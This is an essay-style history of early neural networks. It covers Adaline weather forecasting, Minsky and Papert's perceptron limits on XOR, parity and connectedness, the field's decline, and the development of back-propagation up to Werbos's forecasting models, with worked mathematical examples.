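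The system learned from weather maps without equations for the atmosphere. McGahan and Treado describe the 1963 version, which used surface pressure maps covering 500,000 square miles. The group divided each map into 48 regions and the range of pressures into ten levels, so each map became a list of 48 digits. (McGahan and Treado put each region at about 600 square miles, but the average would be more than 10,000.) Several Adalines, working in parallel, received the list and learned to predict "fair" or "rain" for one locality.

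Hu and Root's inputs were patterns of sea-level pressure and of the change in pressure over the previous 24 hours. The change gives a feed-forward system a short memory. If P_t is today's pressure in a region and P_{t−1} yesterday's, then

aP_t + b(P_t − P_{t−1}) = (a + b)P_t − bP_{t−1},

so a unit that receives today's pressure and the change can compute anything that a linear unit with a two-day lookback window can. Unlike an autoregression, the system did not use past values of the quantity it forecast. It predicted rain from pressure.

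Hu and Root trained the system on 200 patterns, tested it on 100 independent winter cases of rain or no rain in the Bay Area, and compared its results with the official Weather Bureau forecasts. McGahan and Treado call the Stanford system's results "comparable" with those of human forecasters. Later accounts overstate this result. For example, a remembrance of Widrow in Mind Matters (2026) states that the network "beat the local weatherman".

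One hundred cases are too few to support a claim that strong unless the gap is large. If a forecaster is right on 80 days out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 71% to 87%. When two forecasters cover the same days, the comparison depends only on the days when they disagree. If the machine and the Weather Bureau disagreed on 20 of the 100 days, the machine would have had to be right on at least 15 of them, and so ten percentage points ahead overall, for a standard two-sided test to find a significant difference at the 5% level. A result of "comparable" is therefore consistent with either of them being somewhat better. Winter storms also last for days, so neighbouring days provide less information than widely spaced ones would.

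The percentage of correct forecasts also depends on how often it rains. If 30 of the 100 days were wet, a forecaster who always predicted dry weather would be right 70% of the time. The naive forecast, which repeats today's weather, would probably do better in a stormy winter. The Weather Bureau's forecasts were a harder standard than either, so matching them would have been an achievement for a machine that used only pressure maps, though the test covered only one area and one season.

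The training set was small as well. With 48 inputs and a bias, Widrow and Hoff's formula gives a misadjustment of 49/200, or about 25%. If the best possible weights would be wrong on 20 days in 100, the trained ones would be wrong on about 25. If the pressure changes added another 48 inputs, the misadjustment would be nearly 50%. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) describes a 1964 result that an Adaline can learn random answers to about twice as many random patterns as it has weights. With 97 weights that is 194 patterns, so an Adaline could fit 200 random patterns with random "rain" and "fair" labels about a third of the time. A good score on the training maps would therefore prove little, and the independent cases were essential. *Keeping it simple* (2020) quotes Widrow and Lehr's view that Adaline's inability to represent every function is partly a strength,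 because it helps the device generalise.

People can also inspect what a linear system has learned. Each weight belongs to one region, so the weights form a map. If +1 stands for rain, a negative weight means that low pressure in that region counts towards rain, and a meteorologist can check whether the pattern of weights resembles the approach of a Pacific storm. Individual weights are less trustworthy because neighbouring regions usually have similar pressures. Raising one weight and lowering its neighbour by the same amount therefore barely changes the forecast, and 200 maps are too few to determine which weights are right.

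Statistical forecasting of local weather was already routine when Hu and Root published. Glahn (2020), who joined the Weather Bureau in 1958, recalls that about a dozen of its offices had a research forecaster whose work included statistical studies of the surrounding area. The Stanford system was new because it learned its weights step by step from whole maps.

### From Adaline to adaptive filters

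A single Adaline can represent only linearly separable functions. To overcome this limit, the group developed the Madaline ("many Adalines"), in which several Adalines receive the same inputs and a fixed logical unit, such as an OR or a majority vote, combines their outputs. For example, one Adaline can detect when two inputs are both positive, and another when both are negative. An OR unit can then combine their outputs to detect when the inputs have the same sign, which no single Adaline can do.

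Training adjusted only the first layer, and the designer had to choose the second in advance. McGahan and Treado explain the method for an OR unit. If the correct output is −1, training corrects every Adaline with a positive output. If the correct output is +1 and all the Adalines have negative outputs, training corrects only the one whose sum needs the smallest change, to disturb as little as possible of what the others have learned. According to Widrow and Lehr, the group tried and failed to find a learning rule for networks with several adjustable layers, and then turned to adaptive filtering.

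An adaptive filter is the linear part of Adaline, without the threshold. It computes a weighted sum of signals from a tapped delay line, and the LMS rule trains the weights. Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* shows his change of subject, listing a 1963 paper with Hu and others on practical applications, then a report on adaptive filters in 1966, a paper on adaptive antennas in 1967 and one on noise cancelling in 1975. Robert Lucky and colleagues at Bell Laboratories used adaptive filters to correct distortion in high-speed modems, and others used them to remove echoes from long-distance telephone calls. In *Neural Nets for Adaptive Filtering and Adaptive Pattern Recognition*, Widrow and Winter (1988) estimated that a modem with an adaptive filter could send about four times as much data over the same line with the same reliability. They added that neural networks had not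 yet had a comparable commercial impact.

These products did not depend on separating classes, so the single-layer limits that discouraged perceptron research had little effect on them. A weighted sum of past values is often a good model of a signal, and engineers could judge it by its mean squared error even when the data were noisy.

Prediction was one of the standard uses of the adaptive filter. Widrow and Winter noted that a filter needs the desired answer during training, and asked why anyone would want the filter if that answer were available. In forecasting, the answer arrives only later, so their predictor uses two copies of the filter. The first receives the signal delayed by Δ time steps and learns to reproduce the present value from it. The second applies the same weights to the undelayed signal, so its output is a forecast Δ steps ahead. With Δ = 2 for daily data, the first copy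 learns to estimate today's value from values at least two days old, and the second estimates the value for the day after tomorrow from the latest values.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had earlier shown how to compute the best linear predictor from a signal's autocorrelations, which measure how closely its values at different delays are related. In practice these are usually unknown and may change over time. The LMS rule does not need them because it works from the data as they arrive. The predictor remained linear until 1987, when researchers extended it with hidden units.

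## What a single layer cannot compute, and why perceptron research declined

Unlike an adaptive filter, which only has to predict a signal, a pattern recogniser has to divide its inputs into classes, and a single layer of weights can make only some divisions. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a theory of this limit in their book *Perceptrons*. Neural-network research shrank at about the same time, and people still disagree about how much the book contributed.

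### Linear separability and XOR

A threshold unit with two inputs fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. The points where the sum is zero form a straight line, and the unit fires only on one side of it. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more inputs it is the equivalent flat surface in higher dimensions. Two classes of points are linearly separable if one such boundary can divide all the points of one class from all the points of the other.

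The function XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A threshold unit that computed it would need weights and a bias that satisfy four inequalities at once:

| Input | Required output | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the top and bottom lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. They cannot both be true, so there are no suitable weights for any training rule to find.

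Forecasters can meet the same problem. Suppose a shop's sales rise after a month with either a price cut or an advertising campaign, but fall after a month with both or neither. A threshold unit that takes these two facts as inputs cannot learn this rule from any amount of data. A linear model fitted by least squares cannot learn it either. If the four cases are equally common, it gives both inputs a weight of zero and always forecasts the average.

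A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two on/off inputs. The exceptions are XOR and its opposite, which is 1 when the inputs are equal, because they are not linearly separable. With three inputs, the eight possible combinations are the corners of a cube, and a function is separable if a plane can cut off exactly the corners where its value is 1. A plane can cut off no corners in one way, one corner in 8 ways, two corners joined by an edge in 12, three corners of the same face in 24, and four corners in 14 (6 whole faces, and 8 sets of one corner and its three neighbours). Cutting off more than four corners is the same as leaving fewer than four, so the total is 2 × (1 + 8 + 12 + 24) + 14 = 104 of 256 functions. With four inputs, a single unit can compute 1,882 of 65,536 functions, which is less than 3%.

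### Order and parity

A perceptron's A-units can compute features of the raw inputs, and XOR becomes easy if one of them detects that both inputs are on. Minsky and Papert therefore studied how much of the picture each A-unit has to take as input.

Minsky and Papert's perceptron simplifies Rosenblatt's. Each A-unit is a fixed yes/no function of some of the retina's on/off points, and a single trainable unit compares a weighted sum of the results with a threshold. They defined the order of a yes/no question about pictures as the smallest number k such that some perceptron whose functions each look at no more than k points always answers correctly. The perceptron may have any number of functions, with any weights. XOR has order 2, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives the right answer and the product requires a function that looks at both points.

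If each function could take the whole retina as input, the theory would be trivial, because a single function could compute the answer. Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which is based partly on interviews with the people involved, explains that Minsky and Papert found parallel computation interesting only if it combined many pieces of local information.

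Parity is true when the number of "on" points is odd. XOR is parity for two points. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of parity equals the number of points in the retina, so at least one of the functions a perceptron combines to compute it must depend on every point.

Suppose a perceptron of order k computes parity on a retina of n points. Any yes/no function of a few points equals a weighted sum of products of those points. For example, "A or B" equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. We can therefore rewrite the perceptron so that it uses only products of at most k points each. A product is 1 only if all its points are on.

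Rearranging the points does not change how many are on, so the perceptron must still be right after any rearrangement. If the weighted sum for every rearrangement is above the threshold for an odd picture and below it for an even one, so is the average of these sums. In the average, all products of the same size have the same weight, so the sum depends only on m, the number of points that are on. A picture with m points on switches on m products of one point, m(m − 1)/2 products of two points, and so on, which makes the sum a polynomial in m of degree at most k.

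This polynomial must be below the threshold for m = 0, above it for m = 1, below it for m = 2, and so on up to m = n. It therefore crosses the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k is at least n.

The theorem applied directly to Rosenblatt's hardware. According to Olazaran, each A-unit of the Mark I received signals from at most 40 of its 400 sensors, so no setting of the weights could have made the machine compute the parity of its whole retina. Seeing every point is also not the only cost. Written in products, parity for three points is

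(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃,

and the largest weight doubles with each extra point. For 20 points the formula has more than a million products, and the largest weight is 524,288.

### Connectedness

Minsky and Papert also proved that the order of connectedness, the question of whether a figure is all in one piece, grows without limit as the retina grows. On a retina of 100 × 100 points, some of the perceptron's functions would have to depend on many hundreds of points.

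The proof is simpler for perceptrons whose functions each depend on only a small patch of the retina. It uses figures made of three long horizontal bars, one above another. A short connector at the left end joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar, and a connector at the right end does the same. The figure is in one piece only if one connector goes up and the other goes down. If the bars are longer than a patch, no function's patch includes both ends.

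Let S be the perceptron's sum minus its threshold when both connectors are up. The figure is then in two pieces, so S ≤ 0. Moving only the left connector down changes the sum by some amount L and joins the figure into one piece, so S + L > 0. Moving only the right connector down changes the sum by R and also joins the figure, so S + R > 0. No function responds to both changes, so moving both connectors down changes the sum by L + R. The figure is then in two pieces again, so S + L + R ≤ 0. These are the four inequalities for XOR, with S as the bias and L and R as the weights, so they contradict each other.

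Perceptrons of low order can answer some related questions. The Euler number of a figure, which is its number of pieces minus its number of holes, equals the number of points that are on, minus the number of neighbouring pairs that are on, plus the number of 2 × 2 blocks that are on. Each function in this sum depends on at most four points, so a perceptron of order 4 can recognise connectedness if it is given only figures without holes. Minsky and Papert proved that if a property does not change when a figure is stretched or bent, perceptrons of limited order can recognise it only if it depends on the Euler number alone.

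An ordinary computer program can compute both parity and connectedness without difficulty. It can find parity by going through the points one at a time and flipping a single stored bit whenever a point is on. To test connectedness, it can start at any "on" point, mark its "on" neighbours, then theirs, until there are none left to mark, and then check whether any "on" point remains unmarked. Minsky and Papert pointed out how little memory a serial computer needs for such tasks. Olazaran regards the comparison as one of their most effective arguments, because it used the digital computer to support their case.

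### What the theorems cover

The theorems apply to perceptrons without loops that have one trainable layer and whose fixed functions each depend on a limited part of the input. They concern what these machines can represent with any choice of weights, so a better training method would not help.

These results do not rule out networks with several trainable layers. An MLP can compute the parity of n inputs with n hidden threshold units, which is consistent with the theorem because every hidden unit receives every input. Unit 1 fires if at least one input is on, unit 2 if at least two are on, and so on, and the output unit adds their signals with alternating signs. With three inputs on, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with two on it is 1 − 1 = 0. The network still has to grow with the input, whereas a program that flips a bit each time it reads a 1 can handle a sequence of any length because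 it reuses its previous state, as a recurrent network does.

Minsky and Papert said little about networks with several layers in 1969, and they proved nothing against them. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues would carry over, and gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They also called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem. In a 1971 report for the agencies that funded MIT's computing research, they went further, saying they believed that perceptrons with a hidden layer of threshold units could do little more than perceptrons of low order. The parity network above is a counterexample, because no perceptron of low order computes parity.

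### The decline before 1969

Olazaran's evidence contradicts the usual account that Minsky and Papert's book ended neural-network research. It indicates that researchers learned nothing new from the book and had stopped working on networks before it appeared. The Open University says people often credit the book with ending the perceptron's generous funding. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university lecture notes, describes the theorems as correct but blames the way others interpreted them for a near-complete abandonment of the field for over a decade.

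Minsky and Papert's general theorems were new, but researchers had known for years about XOR and the serious limits of single layers. J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate these limits in a 1961 review of learning machines, and noted that the share of functions a single layer can compute becomes "vanishingly small" as inputs are added. Hawkins recommended networks with several layers, but reported that nobody had found a general way to teach the intermediate ones. Rosenblatt's 1961 report lists 15 open problems, including how to train earlier layers and how to separate a figure from its background, which is close to the connectedness problem. Rosenblatt also acknowledged that a simple perceptron trained on a square on the left of its retina could not recognise one on the right if the two had no points in common.

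Two of the three main American projects had also ended before 1969. Widrow's group had turned to adaptive filters because it had failed to train several layers, as Widrow confirmed to Olazaran. The other project was at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where Charles Rosen's group had built Minos, a learning machine with a single trainable layer. The project's funding ran out in about 1966. Rosen told Olazaran that the group had never found a way to train more than one layer, and that everybody knew the problem was critical. His colleague Nils Nilsson thought they had taken the work about as far as they could. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them the programming language LISP, and began work on a mobile robot called Shakey.

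Olazaran concludes that Minsky and Papert's arguments did much of their damage before their book came out, and that the book was the final push. Minsky had publicly attacked the perceptron since the late 1950s, in debates with Rosenblatt that colleagues remembered as a spectator sport. He and Papert began the work for the book after Papert came to MIT in 1963. Minsky also consulted for the SRI group several times, and Rosen complained that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business".

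### Money, training methods and computers

Minsky and Papert favoured symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Its main sponsor was the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never obtained money on ARPA's scale. Denicoff was certain that, well before 1969, Rosenblatt had already failed to attract more funding.

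Other witnesses give different reasons for Rosenblatt's difficulties. Marshall Yovits, who had handled his support at the Navy, recalled that Rosenblatt could not get a security clearance because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War, although the Navy still worked with him. At a memorial in 1971, the Cornell biologist Richard O'Brien said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until recently and was a victim of the Mansfield amendment, which limited the Pentagon's 1970 research budget to work of direct military relevance. O'Brien's figures are hard to reconcile with Denicoff's. Neither man blamed the book.

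Funding and the book were connected, however. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 the network researchers were seeking money for bigger machines but didn't seem to be getting anywhere, and that he and Papert tried at that time to work out what such machines could do. Rosen took a year and a half to two years to persuade ARPA to fund the robot, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons. This suggests that perceptrons already had a poor reputation among sponsors before Minsky and Papert published.

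Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons, and was building one called Tobermory that was meant to see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident on his 43rd birthday, in July 1971. The field lost its best-known advocate, but the other groups had already left and his funding had already shrunk, so his death can better explain why the field did not recover than why it declined.

Rosenblatt's colleague H. D. Block wrote the main reply to Minsky and Papert's book in 1970. He argued that they had treated an early step as the final design, since perceptron researchers were more interested in networks with several layers and feedback. He also pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but it does not help an engineer who needs the right answer. Block could only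 say that the more complex networks looked promising, because nobody had a reliable way to train them.

That gap seems the most important technical reason for the decline, because researchers in all three projects recognised it. The role of computing power is less clear. Yovits thought that Rosenblatt could not have done much with a larger budget, because the necessary hardware did not yet exist. But Papert wrote in *One AI or Many?* (1988) that the influential network demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and could easily have run in 1970. One of these networks learned XOR in 2,232 training steps, which takes well under a million arithmetic operations. Computers of 1970 could certainly do that, so small demonstrations were held back by the lack of a method rather than of computing power, though the same cannot be said of large networks.

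### Minsky and Papert's replies

Minsky's account of the book's effect changed over time. In a 1981 magazine profile by the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, he said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those". He said this was because he and Papert had solved all the easy problems and left nothing for students to do. Neural networks were popular again by 1988, when the expanded edition appeared. In the new material, he and Papert argued that research had stalled because nobody had improved on Rosenblatt's learning rule and because perceptrons could not represent the knowledge that some problems require.

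Papert was more candid about motives in his 1988 essay. He admitted "some hostility" and said that money and effort were being wasted on misleading attempts to put networks to practical use. But he denied that the book was meant to kill the field, and pointed out that more than half of it describes things that perceptrons can do. He blamed the culture of AI, in which researchers looked for one mechanism behind all intelligence and so took a study of a mechanism's limits as a judgment on the mechanism as a whole. His denial is hard to accept in full, since the book, as excerpted in Olazaran's thesis, refers to a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel misconceptions about networks.

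Papert and Minsky also warned in 1988 that the new networks had succeeded only on toy problems and would scale badly. Their point about toy problems was reasonable at the time, but their prediction about scaling was wrong, since engineers now train networks with billions of weights.

In the 2011 interview *The problem with perceptrons*, Minsky still maintained that the problem remains for networks with many layers but no loops. He said that a "false rumor" had persuaded researchers that a different way of training could overcome the limits he and Papert had proved. He was right that no training method can overturn the theorems, and that a loop-free network of fixed size cannot count objects in pictures of every size. But his claim went beyond the theorems, which leave open what networks with several trainable layers can do on a picture of a given size. In 1994 he had joked that the book was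 like the Necronomicon, a fictional book of magic that is "often cited but never read" (quoted in Liu, 2023, *Reading Perceptrons*).

### How the story was written

Minsky and Papert proved theorems about one class of machine and offered an untested opinion about the rest, but readers took their book as a case against neural networks in general. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this to the needs of symbolic AI, which was becoming an established field with its own laboratories, sponsors and authorities. He argues that the belief that networks had failed helped justify the money and prestige symbolic research received. His thesis gives a 1976 example, in which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own.

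When neural networks became successful in the 1980s, researchers rewrote this history because it no longer suited either side. Supporters of networks described a promising field that a misleading book had nearly destroyed. Papert mocked this version as the story of Snow White, with himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill her. Minsky and Papert now had reason to emphasise how narrow their claims had been.

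Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020) describes a distinction that Olazaran borrowed from the sociologist Trevor Pinch. Specialists still working on a question treat a disputed result as open to interpretation, while outsiders treat it as settled history. The perceptron fits this pattern well, since Block and Widrow thought the theorems had little bearing on the networks that interested them, while people outside the field remembered only that perceptrons had been refuted.

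Olazaran's wider claim is harder to accept. He argues that one side's technical superiority cannot explain the outcome, because the outcome decides which side counts as superior. Yet Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson all told him they left because they could not train several layers. Those interviews took place around 1989, when the return of networks gave everyone a reason to present their earlier choices in a good light, but documents from the 1960s support the same technical explanation. Social factors better explain why a temporary obstacle came to look permanent, and why so few people returned to it in the 1970s.

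Some researchers, including Stephen Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen and Christoph von der Malsburg, continued working on neural networks, developing ones that learned without a teacher or stored memories by association. Grossberg taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975 and later accused Minsky and Papert of "intellectual indifference and political hostility" towards his work. He is partisan, but his complaint is evidence that Minsky and Papert affected individual careers even if they did not cause the decline.

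The larger claim that the book caused a general "AI winter" has held up less well. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh tested whether the field shrank in the 1970s by looking at the membership of SIGART, a professional group for AI researchers. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, and Haigh accepts that cuts at ARPA may have hurt the leading laboratories. But a field growing this fast was not shrinking overall, and the cuts had other causes, including a 1973 law that restricted ARPA to work with a direct military purpose.

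Neural networks were largely absent from this growth. According to a later column in Communications of the ACM, the main AI textbooks published between 1977 and 1983 covered only symbolic methods. One of their authors was Nilsson, who had worked on Minos. Neural networks later returned mostly outside AI, the field that had rejected them. According to another column there, people were until recently more likely to call them machine learning than AI.

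## Hidden layers and back-propagation

Back-propagation gave researchers the method they had lacked in the 1960s for training networks with several layers. It calculates how much each weight, including those in the hidden layers, affects the error at the output. Several people worked it out independently between 1970 and 1985. One of them, a Harvard doctoral student named Paul Werbos, first applied it to political forecasting.

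### The credit-assignment problem

In a single-layer network, every weight acts directly on the output, so the least-mean-squares (LMS) rule can change each one in proportion to its input. In a multilayer network, the training data give the right answer for the output unit but not for the hidden units. If the output is too low, an output weight may be too small, or a hidden unit may be wrongly on or off. Deciding which weights to change, and by how much, is the credit-assignment problem.

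A trainer could change each weight slightly and see whether the error falls. This is slow, since a network with 1,000 weights needs 1,000 extra calculations of the output for every example. The method also fails with step functions, which have no slope to follow. If a small change raises a hidden unit's weighted sum from 0.3 to 0.31, the unit still outputs 1 and the error stays the same.

The same change raises a sigmoid unit's output from 0.5744 to 0.5769. The slope of the sigmoid σ is σ(1 − σ), so a program can calculate it from the unit's output alone. The slope is largest, 0.25, when the sum is zero, and close to zero when the sum is far from zero in either direction.

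Widrow and Hoff had avoided the step function by measuring the error before the threshold. That does not work for hidden units, because layers without a nonlinear activation function are equivalent to a single layer. In an interview quoted in the essay *backstory of backpropagation*, Widrow said that his group's units had sharp thresholds and that nobody at the time knew about using smooth ones.

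### Back-propagation through one hidden layer

Consider a network with one hidden layer and one output unit, all with sigmoid activation. Let v_ji be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and w_j the weight from hidden unit j to the output. The biases are a_j and b. The forward pass computes

z_j = Σ_i v_ji x_i + a_j,  h_j = σ(z_j),

s = Σ_j w_j h_j + b,  y = σ(s).

If d is the desired output, the error is E = ½(d − y)². The factor ½ only makes the slope simpler.

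A small change in w_j changes s by h_j times as much. The change in s changes y by y(1 − y) times as much, and the change in y changes E by −(d − y) times as much. The chain rule multiplies these effects:

∂E/∂w_j = −(d − y) · y(1 − y) · h_j = −δh_j, where δ = (d − y) · y(1 − y).

A weight in the first layer has a longer path to the error. A small change in v_ji changes z_j by x_i times as much, h_j by h_j(1 − h_j) times as much, and s by w_j times as much. From s onwards the path is the same as before, so

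∂E/∂v_ji = −δ_j x_i, where δ_j = δ · w_j · h_j(1 − h_j).

This formula solves the credit-assignment problem. Each hidden unit receives a share of the output's error signal δ in proportion to the weight that connects it to the output. Moving every weight against its slope, with step size η, gives

w_j ← w_j + ηδh_j and v_ji ← v_ji + ηδ_j x_i.

A bias follows the same rule with an input of 1. If there are several output units, a hidden unit adds up the error signals from all of them. Further hidden layers repeat this step, although repeated multiplication by slopes can make the signals very small in deep networks.

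Back-propagation is fast because it calculates the error term δ once and reuses it for every weight in the earlier layer. One backward pass gives all the slopes and takes about as much work as one forward pass.

For example, a network with inputs A and B and two hidden units can be trained on one XOR example, A = 1 and B = 0, where the desired output is 1. The starting weights appear in the table below. The hidden sums are 0.5 and −0.5, so the hidden outputs are 0.6225 and 0.3775. The output unit's sum is 0.245, so its output is 0.561, which is 0.439 too low.

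The backward pass starts with δ = 0.439 × 0.561 × 0.439 ≈ 0.108. Both hidden units have a slope of 0.235, so their signals are 0.108 × 1 × 0.235 ≈ 0.025 and 0.108 × (−1) × 0.235 ≈ −0.025. The first unit pushes the output up, so its sum should rise. The second pushes the output down, so its sum should fall. With η = 1 the weights become:

| Unit | Weights and bias before | Weights and bias after |
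|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 (A, B, bias) | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.425, 0.3, 0.125 |
| Hidden 2 (A, B, bias) | −0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.625, 0.2, 0.075 |
| Output (hidden 1, hidden 2, bias) | 1, −1, 0 | 1.067, −0.959, 0.108 |

The weights from B do not change, because B was 0 and had no effect on the output. The new output is 0.607, and the squared error falls from 0.193 to 0.155. Training starts with small random weights because if the two hidden units began with identical weights, they would receive identical signals and remain copies of each other.

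### Two hidden units that compute XOR

Three threshold units from the first section are enough to build XOR. One hidden unit computes "A or B" (weights of 1, bias −0.5) and the other computes "A and B" (weights of 1, bias −1.5). The output unit applies "A but not B" (weights of 1 and −1, bias −0.5) to their outputs, so it fires when the first is on and the second is off.

| A, B | "A or B" | "A and B" | Output |
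|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No straight line separates the two classes of inputs, but a line does separate their hidden-layer outputs. The hidden layer maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, leaving three points that a line can divide by class. Sigmoid units can approximate the same result. With all the weights and biases multiplied by 10, they give outputs of about 0.007, 0.992, 0.992 and 0.007.

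Back-propagation can find such weights from the four examples. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, reported training networks on XOR hundreds of times and failing only twice. Both times the network got stuck in a local minimum, where any small change to the weights increases the error, even though better weights exist elsewhere. It gave the right answer for two of the inputs and 0.5 for the other two, and more training did not help. Networks with more hidden units learned faster, needing about 245 presentations on average with two hidden units and about 120 with 32.

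They also trained a network with four inputs and four hidden units on parity. After 2,825 presentations of each pattern, its hidden units counted how many inputs were off, whereas the hand-built parity network in the previous section counts how many are on.

### Earlier attempts to train several layers

The name "back-propagation" came from Rosenblatt, who in the 1962 edition of *Principles of Neurodynamics* described a "back-propagating error-correction procedure" for a perceptron with two adjustable layers. According to *backstory of backpropagation*, the procedure took the errors at the output units and used rules of thumb to guess errors for the A-units. If the connections into the A-units changed too quickly, learning became unstable, because the features changed while the output layer was still learning to use them. Rosenblatt therefore made these connections change more slowly. The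 procedure could not follow a gradient because the A-units had thresholds.

Alexey Ivakhnenko, working in Soviet Ukraine from 1965, avoided the credit-assignment problem. In the method he and his colleagues developed, each unit computes a quadratic function of two inputs and is fitted by least squares directly to the target output. The units that do best on separate data supply the inputs to the next layer, and the method adds layers until the error stops falling. One such unit can compute XOR, as A + B − 2AB. But the method trains each layer only once, so it never revises an early unit to suit the later ones.

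In 1967, the Japanese engineer Shun'ichi Amari proposed training networks with hidden units by gradient descent, which means repeatedly changing the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Back-propagation is an efficient way to calculate the slopes of the error with respect to the weights, which gradient descent needs. Control engineers had already done similar calculations. In *Who invented backpropagation?*, Schmidhuber (2014) lists work from 1960 onwards, including Amari's, on minimising errors in systems with many stages.

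Seppo Linnainmaa, a master's student in Helsinki, described the efficient general method in a 1970 thesis, with a computer program. Linnainmaa was studying how rounding errors accumulate in long calculations, which meant finding how much a small error at each step would change the final result. This is the same mathematical problem as finding how much each weight in a network affects its error. The thesis was in Finnish and did not concern neural networks. Linnainmaa published an English paper in 1976, but *backstory of backpropagation* finds that almost nobody cited the thesis before the 2010s.

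### Werbos's political forecasts

Werbos wrote that questions about intelligence had led him to back-propagation, and that he applied it to statistics only later. In *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model* (1988), he recalled circulating a version for neural networks in 1971 and 1972, when much of the scientific community found such networks neither interesting nor acceptable. He therefore generalised the method to conventional forecasting models.

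His supervisor, the political scientist Karl Deutsch, suggested forecasting national assimilation with a model that Deutsch had developed with the economist Robert Solow. If A is the number of assimilated people in a country with two languages or cultures, and U the number of unassimilated people, the yearly form of the model is

A_{t+1} = k₁A_t + k₂U_t and U_{t+1} = k₃U_t,

where k₂ is the rate of assimilation. Ordinary regression can estimate these constants. It cannot estimate the exponent p if the rate of assimilation depends on the relative size of the groups, for instance as r((A − U)/(A + U))^p. A program then has to improve its estimates step by step by following the slope of the error. In 1972, one of the largest statistics packages required its users to write their own code for the slopes.

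*Beyond Regression* (Werbos, 1974) splits such a formula into a list of elementary operations, such as sums, products and ratios. The program works up the list to calculate the forecast and back down to calculate the slopes. The downward pass takes at most two calculations per line, however many constants the model has. Werbos called this "dynamic feedback" and noted that the operations could include model neurons.

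It also works for models with memory. One of his examples assumes that people spend in proportion to their "permanent" income P, which adjusts gradually to their actual income Y:

P_t = (1 − k)P_{t−1} + kY_t.

This is simple exponential smoothing with α = k. A change in k affects every year's P, partly through the P of earlier years, so the backward pass has to go from the last year to the first. Programmers later used the same procedure to train recurrent networks.

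Werbos compared three ways of fitting the Deutsch–Solow model. Regression minimises the one-step-ahead forecast error. The second method fits an ARMA (autoregressive moving-average) model, which also uses past forecast errors and so allows for inaccurate data. The third, which he called "robust", runs the model forward from its starting values without correcting it against later data, and chooses the constants that keep the whole path close to the observations.

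On simulated data, the ARMA method estimated the constants with about half the error of regression. On the real populations, its long-term forecasts were only slightly better. The robust method cut the long-term errors roughly in half. Thirty- to forty-year forecasts of the percentage of a population that was assimilated had errors between 0% and 2% in 16 of 20 cases. The errors in the other four were 2.68%, 3.08%, 3.09% and 6.21%.

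These errors are small, but assimilation is usually slow, so even a naive forecast could do well in a country where the percentage barely changed. Comparing methods on the same data gives better evidence of skill. Werbos used back-propagation to fit the ARMA models, while the successful robust forecasts came from special programs that exploited the model's simplicity. The thesis showed that back-propagation worked on forecasting models, but the improvement came mainly from choosing a better error to minimise.

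The robust method has its own weakness. Werbos's later slides, *Time-Series Prediction*, give the example of a wave whose timing drifts at random. A model that runs forward from the start without correction gradually falls out of step with it. The slides also report that combining the two approaches halved the errors of either one alone in forecasts of Latin American national income.

### The gas-market model

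In the early 1980s, Werbos applied back-propagation to a forecasting model that the US Department of Energy had used to study the deregulation of natural gas. He rewrote the model's 1,500 lines of code as 73 equations, and later expanded them to 83. The model had loops, because each year's supply, demand and price depended on one another as well as on the previous year, so Werbos extended back-propagation to handle them.

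He used back-propagation to calculate how much each of the model's assumptions affected a chosen forecast. This took a single run, whereas changing the assumptions one at a time would have taken hundreds. He did not train the model or test its accuracy.

The model forecast an average residential gas price of $7.30 in 1990, in 1979 dollars. The most influential parameter was an exponent of 0.806, which determined how strongly each year's exploration for gas depended on the previous year's. Its effect was about six times that of the next most influential parameter. Werbos checked this by rerunning the original model with other values of the exponent, and found that 0.796 gave a price of $8.23 and 0.816 gave $6.18. The exponent's standard error was 0.08, eight times the size of these changes, so the data could not determine the price precisely.

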